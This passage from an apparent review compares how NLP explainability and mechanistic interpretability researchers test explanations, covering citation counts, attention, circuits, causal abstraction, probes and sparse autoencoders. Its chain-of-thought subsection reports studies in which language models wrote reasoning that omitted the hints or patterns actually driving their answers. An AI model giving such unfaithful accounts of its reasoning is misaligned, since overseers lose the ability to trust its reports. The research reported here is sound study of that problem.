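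*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker et al., 2022), an earlier survey, reviewed methods for studying the inner workings of neural networks in 21 subsections. Only one was about circuits, and the AI safety community had done a significant part of the work in only four. Stephen Casper, a co-author, later used these counts to urge that community to read more widely.

Someone who read only safety-oriented research in 2022 would thus have missed most of the methods in the survey. But the counts depend on how Räuker and colleagues divided their subject, and they give a subsection on a few papers the same weight as one on a hundred. They also don't measure what researchers read, and people who produce a small part of a literature can know the rest of it well.

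### Why the boundary between the communities is hard to measure

Mosbach and colleagues could not have detected a split between the two communities, because they treated both as one field. Their definition of interpretability covers attribution, probing and mechanistic interpretability, along with studies of bias and robustness. They count a citation from an EMNLP circuit paper to an ACL paper on probes among the 846 citations within the track.

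A deeper problem is that the graph excludes the clearest cases of separation. A paper from outside ACL and EMNLP enters only if it cites one of the original 9,248 papers or one of them cites it, so any mechanistic interpretability work with no citations to or from those papers is missing.

A study of the boundary would first have to decide who belongs on each side. Saphra and Wiegreffe classify papers by the background and professional networks of their lead authors, which no citation database records. Venue is a poor substitute because NLP researchers increasingly publish at general machine learning conferences. Keyword searches are not much better, since they miss relevant papers that do not use the term and can return unrelated ones. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched a database for "mechanistic interpretability", the results included papers about mechanisms in other sciences, such as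 biology.

Much of the early mechanistic research is also poorly represented in citation databases. Semantic Scholar builds its citation graph largely by extracting the bibliography from each paper's PDF and matching the entries to papers it already holds, as Kinney and colleagues describe. A LessWrong post or an article on Anthropic's website usually has no PDF from which to extract a bibliography. A conference paper's citation of the post can appear in the graph only if the post has its own record in the database. Google Scholar lists some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, but a commenter in the thread *google scholar is now listing some ea forum posts* could not tell whether it included all of them or filtered them somehow.

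A count based on papers alone would leave out many of the places where alignment researchers discussed their work, and the amount of missing material may be large. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 articles from the Alignment Forum and 1,326 from blogs and personal websites, compared with 707 alignment papers from arXiv. The collection covers all of alignment research, in which applied work tended to go to arXiv and theory to the forum, so the imbalance may be smaller for interpretability, which involves many experiments. A forum post may also contain much less than a paper.

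Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge this gap and name LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Anthropic's blog among the sources they left out. They note that survey respondents mentioned some blog posts, which partly makes up for the omission. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of AI safety research, has a similar gap because it covers only peer-reviewed work, although it describes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as central platforms for parts of the field.

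Web posts missing from a citation database could bias a count in either direction. Elhage and colleagues cited NLP research on attention heads in an article on Anthropic's website. If the database lacks those references, the two communities look further apart than they were. But it may also lack posts that cite no NLP research, which would make the communities look closer than they were.

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of citations between the two interpretability communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies a similar divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. It uses co-authorship because citations are a noisy sign of whether ideas have been taken up. Co-authorship is better evidence of contact, but it misses people who learn from each other's work without collaborating.

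*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines how AI ethics and AI safety papers discuss each other's field. A quarter of the AI ethics papers refer to AI safety at least once. Yet the study classes 95.4% of papers across both fields as disengaged, and only 163 papers confront the other field's ideas, accept them alongside their own or try to connect the two. If references between the interpretability communities are equally superficial, a citation count would overstate how much the two groups learned from each other. Researchers would have to read the passages around the citations to find out whether a circuit paper used an earlier probing result or only listed it under related work.

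## What each community accepts as an explanation

Researchers in NLP explainability and mechanistic interpretability can read and cite each other's papers and still disagree about what it takes to explain a model. In NLP explainability, the standard grew out of a distinction between explanations that are true of a model and explanations that merely convince people. Mechanistic interpretability researchers first set out to reverse-engineer networks as one would a compiled program, and then had to work out how to tell whether they had succeeded.

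### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative is given "A dull film with a wooden lead. 2/10." It answers "negative" with 98% probability. An explanation tool highlights "dull", and most readers would accept that. But this classifier has learned to rely on scores. Removing "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" only to 97%, while removing "2/10" lowers it to 40%. The explanation is plausible, because it convinces people, but it isn't faithful, because it doesn't reflect how the classifier reached its answer. Anyone who trusted the explanation would be surprised by how badly the classifier did on reviews without scores.

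In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg asked researchers to say whether they were testing an explanation's plausibility or its faithfulness. The terms were not new, and they traced this sense of "faithful" to 1985, but many researchers mixed them up or never named the one they meant. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was dangerous. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because a judge who sees it alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might believe that it shows the model's reasoning.

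Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation. Showing that an explanation is useful does not establish that it is faithful either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this tool because they would learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, even though the highlights would not reflect the model's reasoning.

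That leaves tests on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing ones relied on three assumptions, which they did not necessarily endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

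The assumption that two models with identical answers should get the same explanation is the hardest to accept, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same result. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) says that mechanistic interpretability is often motivated by the opposite idea, that a task has many possible solutions and a model's outputs do not show which one it uses. Under the NLP assumption, different explanations for two such models count against the method, but on the mechanistic view, the method may have found a real difference.

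The assumption about parts of the input is the basis for deletion tests like the one on "dull". DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned such tests into a benchmark with seven datasets. One of their scores is comprehensiveness:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

Here p is the probability of the model's original answer. In the example, "dull" scores 0.01 and "2/10" scores 0.58. The other score, sufficiency, measures whether the highlighted words alone are enough for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues also compare the highlights with passages that people marked as evidence, but report this agreement separately, as a measure of plausibility.

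Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass every test. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic can always find such an input. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### The attention dispute

NLP researchers had reached this position partly through an argument about attention. In the recurrent classifiers of the time, attention was an extra layer. The network produced a hidden state for each word, and the attention layer gave each hidden state a weight α, with the weights adding up to 1. The prediction depended on the weighted sum:

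h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + α₃h₃ + …

Researchers often displayed attention weights as a heat map over the text, which seemed to show which words had led to the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the weights really showed this. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

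They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Attention and gradients had an average correlation of about 0.44 on IMDb film reviews. On a task that separates posts about hockey from posts about baseball, it was 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to about 0.67 on the reviews and at least 0.75 on the sports posts. This is probably because the hidden state at each word in a recurrent network also contains information about neighbouring words, so a high weight at "waste" may partly reflect the words around it.

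Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model's attention was concentrated on "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". They found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same prediction. A reader who saw only the second heat map might conclude that "was" made the review negative. There were exceptions, such as a model that detected diabetes in hospital records. Changing its attention weights usually did change the prediction, probably because a few words were enough to identify the diagnosis.

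Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had inserted weights by hand, separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also had many sets of weights to choose from that would give the same result, because an average IMDb review has 179 tokens and the model only has to combine them into one number. Jain and Wallace had themselves noted that the model might be unlikely to produce their altered weights.

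Wiegreffe and Pinter changed the test in four ways:

- They fixed all the attention weights to be equal. On two news datasets the classifiers did almost as well as before, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these datasets from the argument: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it."
- They trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. On one dataset of film reviews it hardly varied, but for hospital patients without diabetes it varied a lot, which made the altered weights there less impressive.
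- They gave the attention weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its neighbours, to test whether the weights carry useful information about the words.
- They trained a complete second model to match the original's predictions with attention as different as possible, using one set of parameters for the whole dataset.

The last test confirmed part of the original claim. On IMDb, the second model classified reviews as well as the original, with an F1 score of 0.906 compared with the original's 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.69. But the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found by treating each review separately.

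The strongest evidence for attention came from the simpler model. On IMDb it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the original network, but only 0.700 with weights from the model trained to produce different ones. This suggests that the original weights held some information about which words matter, and that the alternatives usually did not. On a task about types of anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked just as well.

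"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" both show that a model can keep its predictions while its attention changes substantially. Whether this disqualifies attention as an explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Some authors define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their own past actions. On that definition, a second attention heat map does not invalidate the first, and researchers would have to test the explanations by asking people whether they are convincing, which Jain and Wallace did not do. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as *an* explanation but not *the* explanation. They accept that finding different attention for the same prediction is a problem if the heat map is supposed to show what caused the prediction.

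Researchers kept using attention after the dispute, but what they had to show changed. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several modified forms of attention inspired by the criticism. It also reports that Bastings and Filippova asked, more bluntly, why anyone worried about attention when saliency methods already existed. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith tested attention by removing words in order of importance and seeing how soon the decision flipped. Attention multiplied by its gradient predicted these flips better than attention alone.

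*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) follows the same pattern in defending attention. It describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. It repeats the argument that attention is one explanation among several, but it also tests whether the predictions change when the sentences with the highest attention are removed.

### Testing a circuit

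Mechanistic interpretability researchers knew about this dispute. Wang and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace when they warn that explanations of models can easily mislead, and propose their criteria for circuits as the remedy. They still read attention patterns, and found that the heads that output the correct name in their GPT-2 circuit put an average of 59% of their attention on it. But they also patched the direct path from each head to the output and tested whether the heads copy whatever name they attend to. The three main heads did so more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that mechanistic interpretability researchers still use attention patterns as saliency maps, but more often back them up with causal tests.

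To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replace everything outside it with average activations and see how well the remainder does the task. They write F(C) for the average margin by which circuit C prefers the right name to the wrong one, and F(M) for the margin of the full model, which is 3.56. Their measure of **faithfulness** is the gap between them:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the full model's performance.

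This score can miss parts of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, and either is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them gets a perfect score. GPT-2 turned out to have a similar kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that output the name, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore added **completeness**. For every set K of components in the circuit, removing K should affect the circuit and the full model equally, so this difference should be small:

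|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the case with two circuits, K can be the one the researcher found. Removing K leaves nothing in the proposed explanation, so it fails the task, while the full model still succeeds using its other circuit. This large difference shows that the explanation left out a circuit.

The last criterion, **minimality**, is meant to keep out irrelevant parts. For each component v there should be some set K of other components in the circuit such that, once K is gone, removing v makes a clear difference:

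|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The GPT-2 circuit passed this test in a weak sense, since every component made a difference of at least 1% of the original margin. Its completeness was more doubtful. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small differences. But when the researchers searched for bad cases, they found sets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin.

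They also built a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the correct answer. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. Tests on random subsets found that it was less complete, although the deliberate search found equally bad cases for both circuits.

Two of these tests closely resemble the scores in ERASER. When K is empty, completeness tests whether the circuit is enough on its own, which is sufficiency applied to components instead of words. When K is the whole circuit, it tests whether the rest of the model fails without the circuit, which is comprehensiveness. Yao and colleagues' measures of sufficiency and necessity for the agreement circuit follow the same two ideas. Wang and colleagues added tests on the subsets in between, which detect redundancy, and a test for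 minimality. ERASER's two faithfulness scores do not penalise excess, so an explanation that highlighted the entire text would do well on both.

Wang and colleagues do not cite DeYoung and colleagues or Jacovi and Goldberg. They may have known the papers, but keeping or removing a part to see what happens is an obvious enough test that two groups could arrive at it separately. The difference in vocabulary suggests they did. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's reasoning, and say one that merely reproduces the model's decisions has "fidelity". Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" for something closer to fidelity.

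A circuit's score also depends on the sentences researchers test it on. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, on the same name task in GPT-2, one automatically discovered circuit had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit was already poor on the two-person sentences, so the result is weak evidence about the hand-built one. But it supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to assess faithfulness separately for different kinds of input.

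### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests whether a researcher is right about what the parts of a circuit compute, which comparing the circuit's output with the model's does not show. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, states where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables, and checks whether changing those variables in the network has the effect the algorithm predicts.

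For subject-verb agreement, the algorithm could have one variable, the number of the subject, and choose "are" for plural and "is" for singular. The researcher might claim that a particular direction in the hidden state stores this variable. The base input is "The keys to the cabinet", and the source input is "The key to the cabinet". In the algorithm, copying the variable from the source to the base changes the answer to "is". Copying the activation along the chosen direction should do the same to the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), call this an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a prediction made in advance. The score is the share of predictions that come true:

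interchange intervention accuracy = (interventions where network and algorithm agree) / (all interventions)

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of what testing with interventions adds to testing outputs. A network takes two true-or-false inputs and gives the right answer for all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two internal variables, so four base inputs and four source inputs give 32 possible interventions. The network and the algorithm disagree on six of these, so the network's accuracy on the interventions is 26/32, or 81.25%. Its outputs match the algorithm's, but its internal workings are not quite the same. Further training on the interventions raised this accuracy to 100% without changing the network's behaviour, so the two versions make the same predictions but compute them differently.

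Causal abstraction comes closer than the circuit criteria to Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of faithfulness, because it tests a claim about intermediate steps. It also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, as they wanted. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) says perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complex tasks, so it uses interchange intervention accuracy as a graded measure. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this accuracy as its "faithfulness metric".

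NLP explainability research also deserves credit for this standard, since Geiger's early patching work appeared at BlackboxNLP. Researchers have since applied the standard to an old concern in NLP, that explanations written by a separate text generator have no guarantee of faithfulness, which was one of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples. *CAuSE* (2025) uses a second model to explain a classifier in ordinary language, and its training rewards matching outputs when both models undergo the same interchange interventions.

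The method requires someone to think of the algorithm first, and a high score does not rule out a different algorithm that would score just as well.

### A complete path, and other criteria

Saphra and Wiegreffe name Geiger and Mueller among the researchers who require an explanation to trace an unbroken causal path from input to output, so the strictest definition of "mechanistic" comes partly from people who publish at NLP venues.

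The GPT-2 circuit is not a complete path, because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but when they removed all of them together, the model could no longer do the task. They also could not explain why one important group of heads attends where it does.

An explanation may not always need to give a complete causal account. Saphra and Wiegreffe point to psychological research in which people explain an event by its nearest causes. A complete account of a large model could be too long for anyone to understand, which would defeat the purpose of an explanation. But the nearest causes are not enough for a researcher who wants to predict what a model will do in a new situation, because the unexplained steps may behave differently there.

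In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) formally define a mechanistic explanation by four conditions. It must be about the network itself, not the surrounding software that picks words or calls tools. It must also refer to things that exist in the network, trace the causes step by step without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

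Most of these conditions restate earlier demands. The step-by-step condition repeats the demand for a complete path, and NLP researchers had been testing falsifiable predictions since they began deleting words from inputs. The GPT-2 circuit meets the falsifiability condition well. Wang and colleagues predicted from it that repeating the correct name would confuse the model, and the rate of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they repeated the other name as a control, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

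Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two meanings of faithfulness. "Behavioural faithfulness", which they attribute to Wang and colleagues, requires an explanation to produce the same outputs as the model. "Explanatory faithfulness" requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the model's activations at each layer. This second meaning returns to Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier use of the word but makes the requirement more exact.

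The definition depends on the network containing an explanation to match. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct description. Biologists study cells, organs or whole animals depending on their question, without treating any one level as the true one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede part of this. They hold that the best explanation depends on which concepts a reader already has and how much precision the task requires, so human readers still matter even in a standard based on what happens inside the model.

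The clearest addition is in their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which borrows criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between explanations that both fit the evidence. For instance, a good explanation should be "hard to vary". Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation E as

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

and count it as hard to vary if no small change would raise the score. Take the claim that a model matches the verb to the subject. Adding an exception for sentences with "of" makes the claim more complicated, so the exception is worth having only if it improves the fit enough to pay for itself. Deletion tests and circuit scores contain no such rule, although minimality also favours simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that current methods in mechanistic interpretability often neglect simplicity, as well as the search for general laws that hold across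 networks.

### Faithfulness in written reasoning

Safety researchers also apply the term "faithfulness" to a model's own account of its reasoning. Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. These steps can read like an explanation without being faithful, because a model can write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in another way.

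Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models multiple-choice questions with worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even where it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. This is the same problem as with "2/10" and "dull", except that the model itself produces the misleading explanation. The paper describes such reasoning as plausible but misleading, which keeps the distinction from NLP.

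In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the written reasoning. The method is similar to deleting words from a film review. The paper quotes and cites Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, so in this case safety researchers credited the NLP source of the concept.

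*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a later paper from Anthropic, used a narrower test. It measured how often models that had used a hint in the question mentioned the hint in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time. This low rate is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a high rate would be of faithfulness, because a model could mention the hint and still misreport other parts of its reasoning.

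None of this is mechanistic interpretability by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. They class reading a chain of thought as explaining the whole system, including the text generated so far, rather than the network itself. In safety-related research, the same word now covers three tests: whether a circuit reproduces a model's output, whether an algorithm predicts the effect of an intervention, and whether written reasoning reports what influenced an answer. A model or method could do well on one test and badly on the others.

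### What the explanations are for

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that the two communities have different standards because they have different goals. According to the paper, most research on explainable AI aims to explain particular situations to particular people, for example by telling someone which details would have to change for them to get a different decision. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want to know how a system works as a whole.

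One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A saliency map can show that the label mattered, but not why it outweighed the fruit. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which explains the mistake and helps predict others like it.

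This contrast fits heat maps better than it fits NLP explainability as a whole. When Linzen and colleagues tested what LSTMs had learned about grammar, they were writing for other researchers, as circuit researchers do, rather than explaining individual predictions to users. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but their tests don't yet match that goal because they typically validate a circuit on sentences built from a few templates. The table compares the standards in typical work from each community.

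| | NLP explainability community | Mechanistic interpretability community |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out which words or what linguistic information a model relies on | Reconstruct the computation that produces a behaviour, ideally in full |
| Object explained | A single prediction, or the information in a hidden state | One behaviour of one model on a defined set of inputs |
| Required test | Remove or change what the explanation picks out and measure the effect on the prediction, without relying on human judgement of the explanation | Ablate or patch components and compare the result with the full model or a proposed algorithm |
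| Accepted failure | The explanation is faithful only for some models, tasks or inputs, and leaves out the steps in between | The circuit reproduces most of the behaviour, with some components unexplained and little evidence about other inputs |

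## Tests on models with random weights

A neural network starts training with random weights, so anything it learns must make it differ from an untrained network. Researchers can therefore check an explanation method by also running it on a copy of the network with random weights. If the explanation looks just as good, it is not evidence of learned computation. Since 2018, researchers have applied this check to saliency maps, probes and sparse autoencoders, and each time some popular methods or measures did badly.

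### Saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran two tests on an image classifier's saliency maps. In one, they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a second classifier until it had memorised them. A method that gives the same map for both classifiers cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

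Maps made from plain gradients changed a great deal when the weights were randomised, so they passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Readers may mistake the outline of a bird in such a map, which was already in the photograph, for evidence that the classifier recognised the bird.

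With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were no longer related to the original signs.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that whether a method passes these tests depends on the images. It describes tests on pictures of two objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for trained models and gave a visibly different map for a model with random weights, so it passed, as plain gradients did. When a picture contains only one object, a trained and an untrained network may both produce maps that highlight it. Guided backpropagation's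 failure in 2018 therefore shows that its maps were poor evidence on those images, but not that the method always ignores the model.

### Probes on untrained encoders

Zhang and Bowman (2018) reported a similar problem with probes in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, a month before the saliency paper appeared. They compared how much grammar an LSTM learns from different training tasks, and included an untrained LSTM for comparison. Their probes labelled each word with its part of speech, or with one of 1,327 finer categories that describe how the word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on the finer categories.

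An untrained LSTM scrambles its input, but it scrambles the same words in the same way every time. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were learning to recognise words from the scrambled vectors and memorising their labels. To test this, they first gave the probes only 1% of the labelled data, which left much less to memorise. The best trained model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer categories. The untrained LSTM fell below every trained model, and even below a rule that gives each word its most common label. They then trained probes to name a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and these probes did better on the untrained LSTM than on any trained model.

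The trained models had therefore learned some grammar, but a high probe score alone was not enough to show this. Zhang and Bowman credit the comparison with untrained models to Conneau and colleagues, who had included untrained LSTMs in their ten NLP probing tests earlier that year and found that these beat many trained models on several tests.

### Control tasks

A year later, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They kept the trained model and randomised the task. In ordinary part-of-speech tagging, a probe chooses among 45 labels. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "keys" might always be an adjective. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and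 memorising its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tried this on ELMo, a widely used LSTM language model. A linear probe on its first layer labelled 97.2% of words correctly and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units, a size many researchers had used, was slightly more accurate, at 97.3%, but scored 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, made little difference.

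Selectivity can also correct a comparison with an untrained network that misleadingly suggests a trained layer has learned almost nothing about parts of speech. A linear probe had an accuracy of 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% with an untrained LSTM in ELMo's place, but selectivity was 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network. Individual words were harder to recognise from ELMo's second layer, so the probe must have relied more on something that ELMo had learned.

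Control tasks are open to objection too, because the subtraction assumes that the probe alone accounts for success on the control task, while some representations may make individual words easy to recognise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task of this kind, which would have made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A low selectivity score is therefore a reason to run further tests, not proof that the probe has learned the task by itself.

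### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers later met the same problem in sparse autoencoders, where it affects the scores that people use to judge whether the latents mean anything. An SAE may have tens of thousands of latents, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have language models do it. The result is an auto-interpretability score, which they typically compute in four steps:

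1. Collect passages in which the latent is active.
2. Ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common, for example "plural nouns".
3. Give a language model this description and some new examples, and ask it to predict where the latent is active.
4. Score the predictions.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly used a version called fuzzing. Each example has marks around certain words, and the language model must judge whether those words activate the latent. Given the description "plural nouns", it should accept a mark on "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet" and reject one on "to". The score, AUROC, is the probability that a correctly marked example gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

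The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They compared five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- the same, but with the trained model's input and output word vectors;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector for every token, so that no word ever looks the same twice.

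Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested descriptions of 100 latents sampled from each SAE. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. For the smallest model, the descriptions scored lower on the random versions than on the trained one.

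The good scores disappear in the control, where every token gets a new vector, which suggests that they depend on each word having a fixed input vector. A random transformer normally gives the same word the same input vector each time, and some trace of that vector survives in the later layers. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a single word. Such a latent is very easy to describe and predict, so it gets an excellent score even though the transformer has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman found much the same shortcut in probes on untrained LSTMs. Heap and colleagues leave the exact cause open, but their experiments on small artificial networks suggest that random layers can preserve sparse structure in the input and may even add some.

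Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained models from random ones. It is the entropy of a latent's activity over different tokens:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds only to "keys" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different plural nouns has an entropy of 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The control also had high entropy, because its latents responded to noise, so high entropy alone does not make a latent meaningful. A latent that responds to many words also needs a good description to count as a concept.

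Some earlier comparisons with random models were more favorable to SAEs. Heap and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that auto-interpretability scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. This fits the gap that Heap and colleagues saw in the smallest Pythia model. They also cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from a random one. Language may be a special case because many concepts correspond to particular rare words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to any one symbol in the game record.

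The paper first circulated under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The later title describes a failure of the metrics, which fits the evidence better. An SAE on a trained model could contain both latents for single words and latents for things the model has learned, and an average over 100 latents would not show how many there are of each.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

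SAEs also start with random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several SAEs on the same activations and changed only these starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only about 30% of them. Some of the unshared latents still looked meaningful. In a smaller model, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a description that scored 0.865, while the closest latent in another SAE was unrelated. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had higher scores on average, but a good score does not show that a latent is one of a fixed set of features that the model uses.

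In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether SAEs find the right features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time and some active far more often than others. They trained four types of SAE on these activations. All four explained about 71% of the variance, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and almost all of the directions they recovered were very common ones.

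The exception was TopK, a type that keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input. It recovered 43% of the true directions. In an easier version of the test, where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types recovered only 3 of the 3,200. But TopK did not keep this advantage on activations from a real language model, where the true directions are unknown.

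For the real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random ones. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the latents' directions. The baselines restrict one of these parts:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the directions can change a little, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
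- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely fix when each latent responds, and the SAE learns the directions and activation thresholds.

The researchers scored them on reconstruction and three other measures. Auto-interpretability measured how accurately GPT-4o-mini predicted whether a passage activates a latent. Sparse probing tested whether a single latent can predict a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Causal editing tested whether swapping the values of some latents can change one fact without changing others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

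Comparing the raw scores can mislead, since an SAE that had learned nothing would still get some answers right. A fairer figure is the share of the trained SAE's advantage over chance that the baseline also achieves:

share = (baseline − chance) / (trained SAE − chance)

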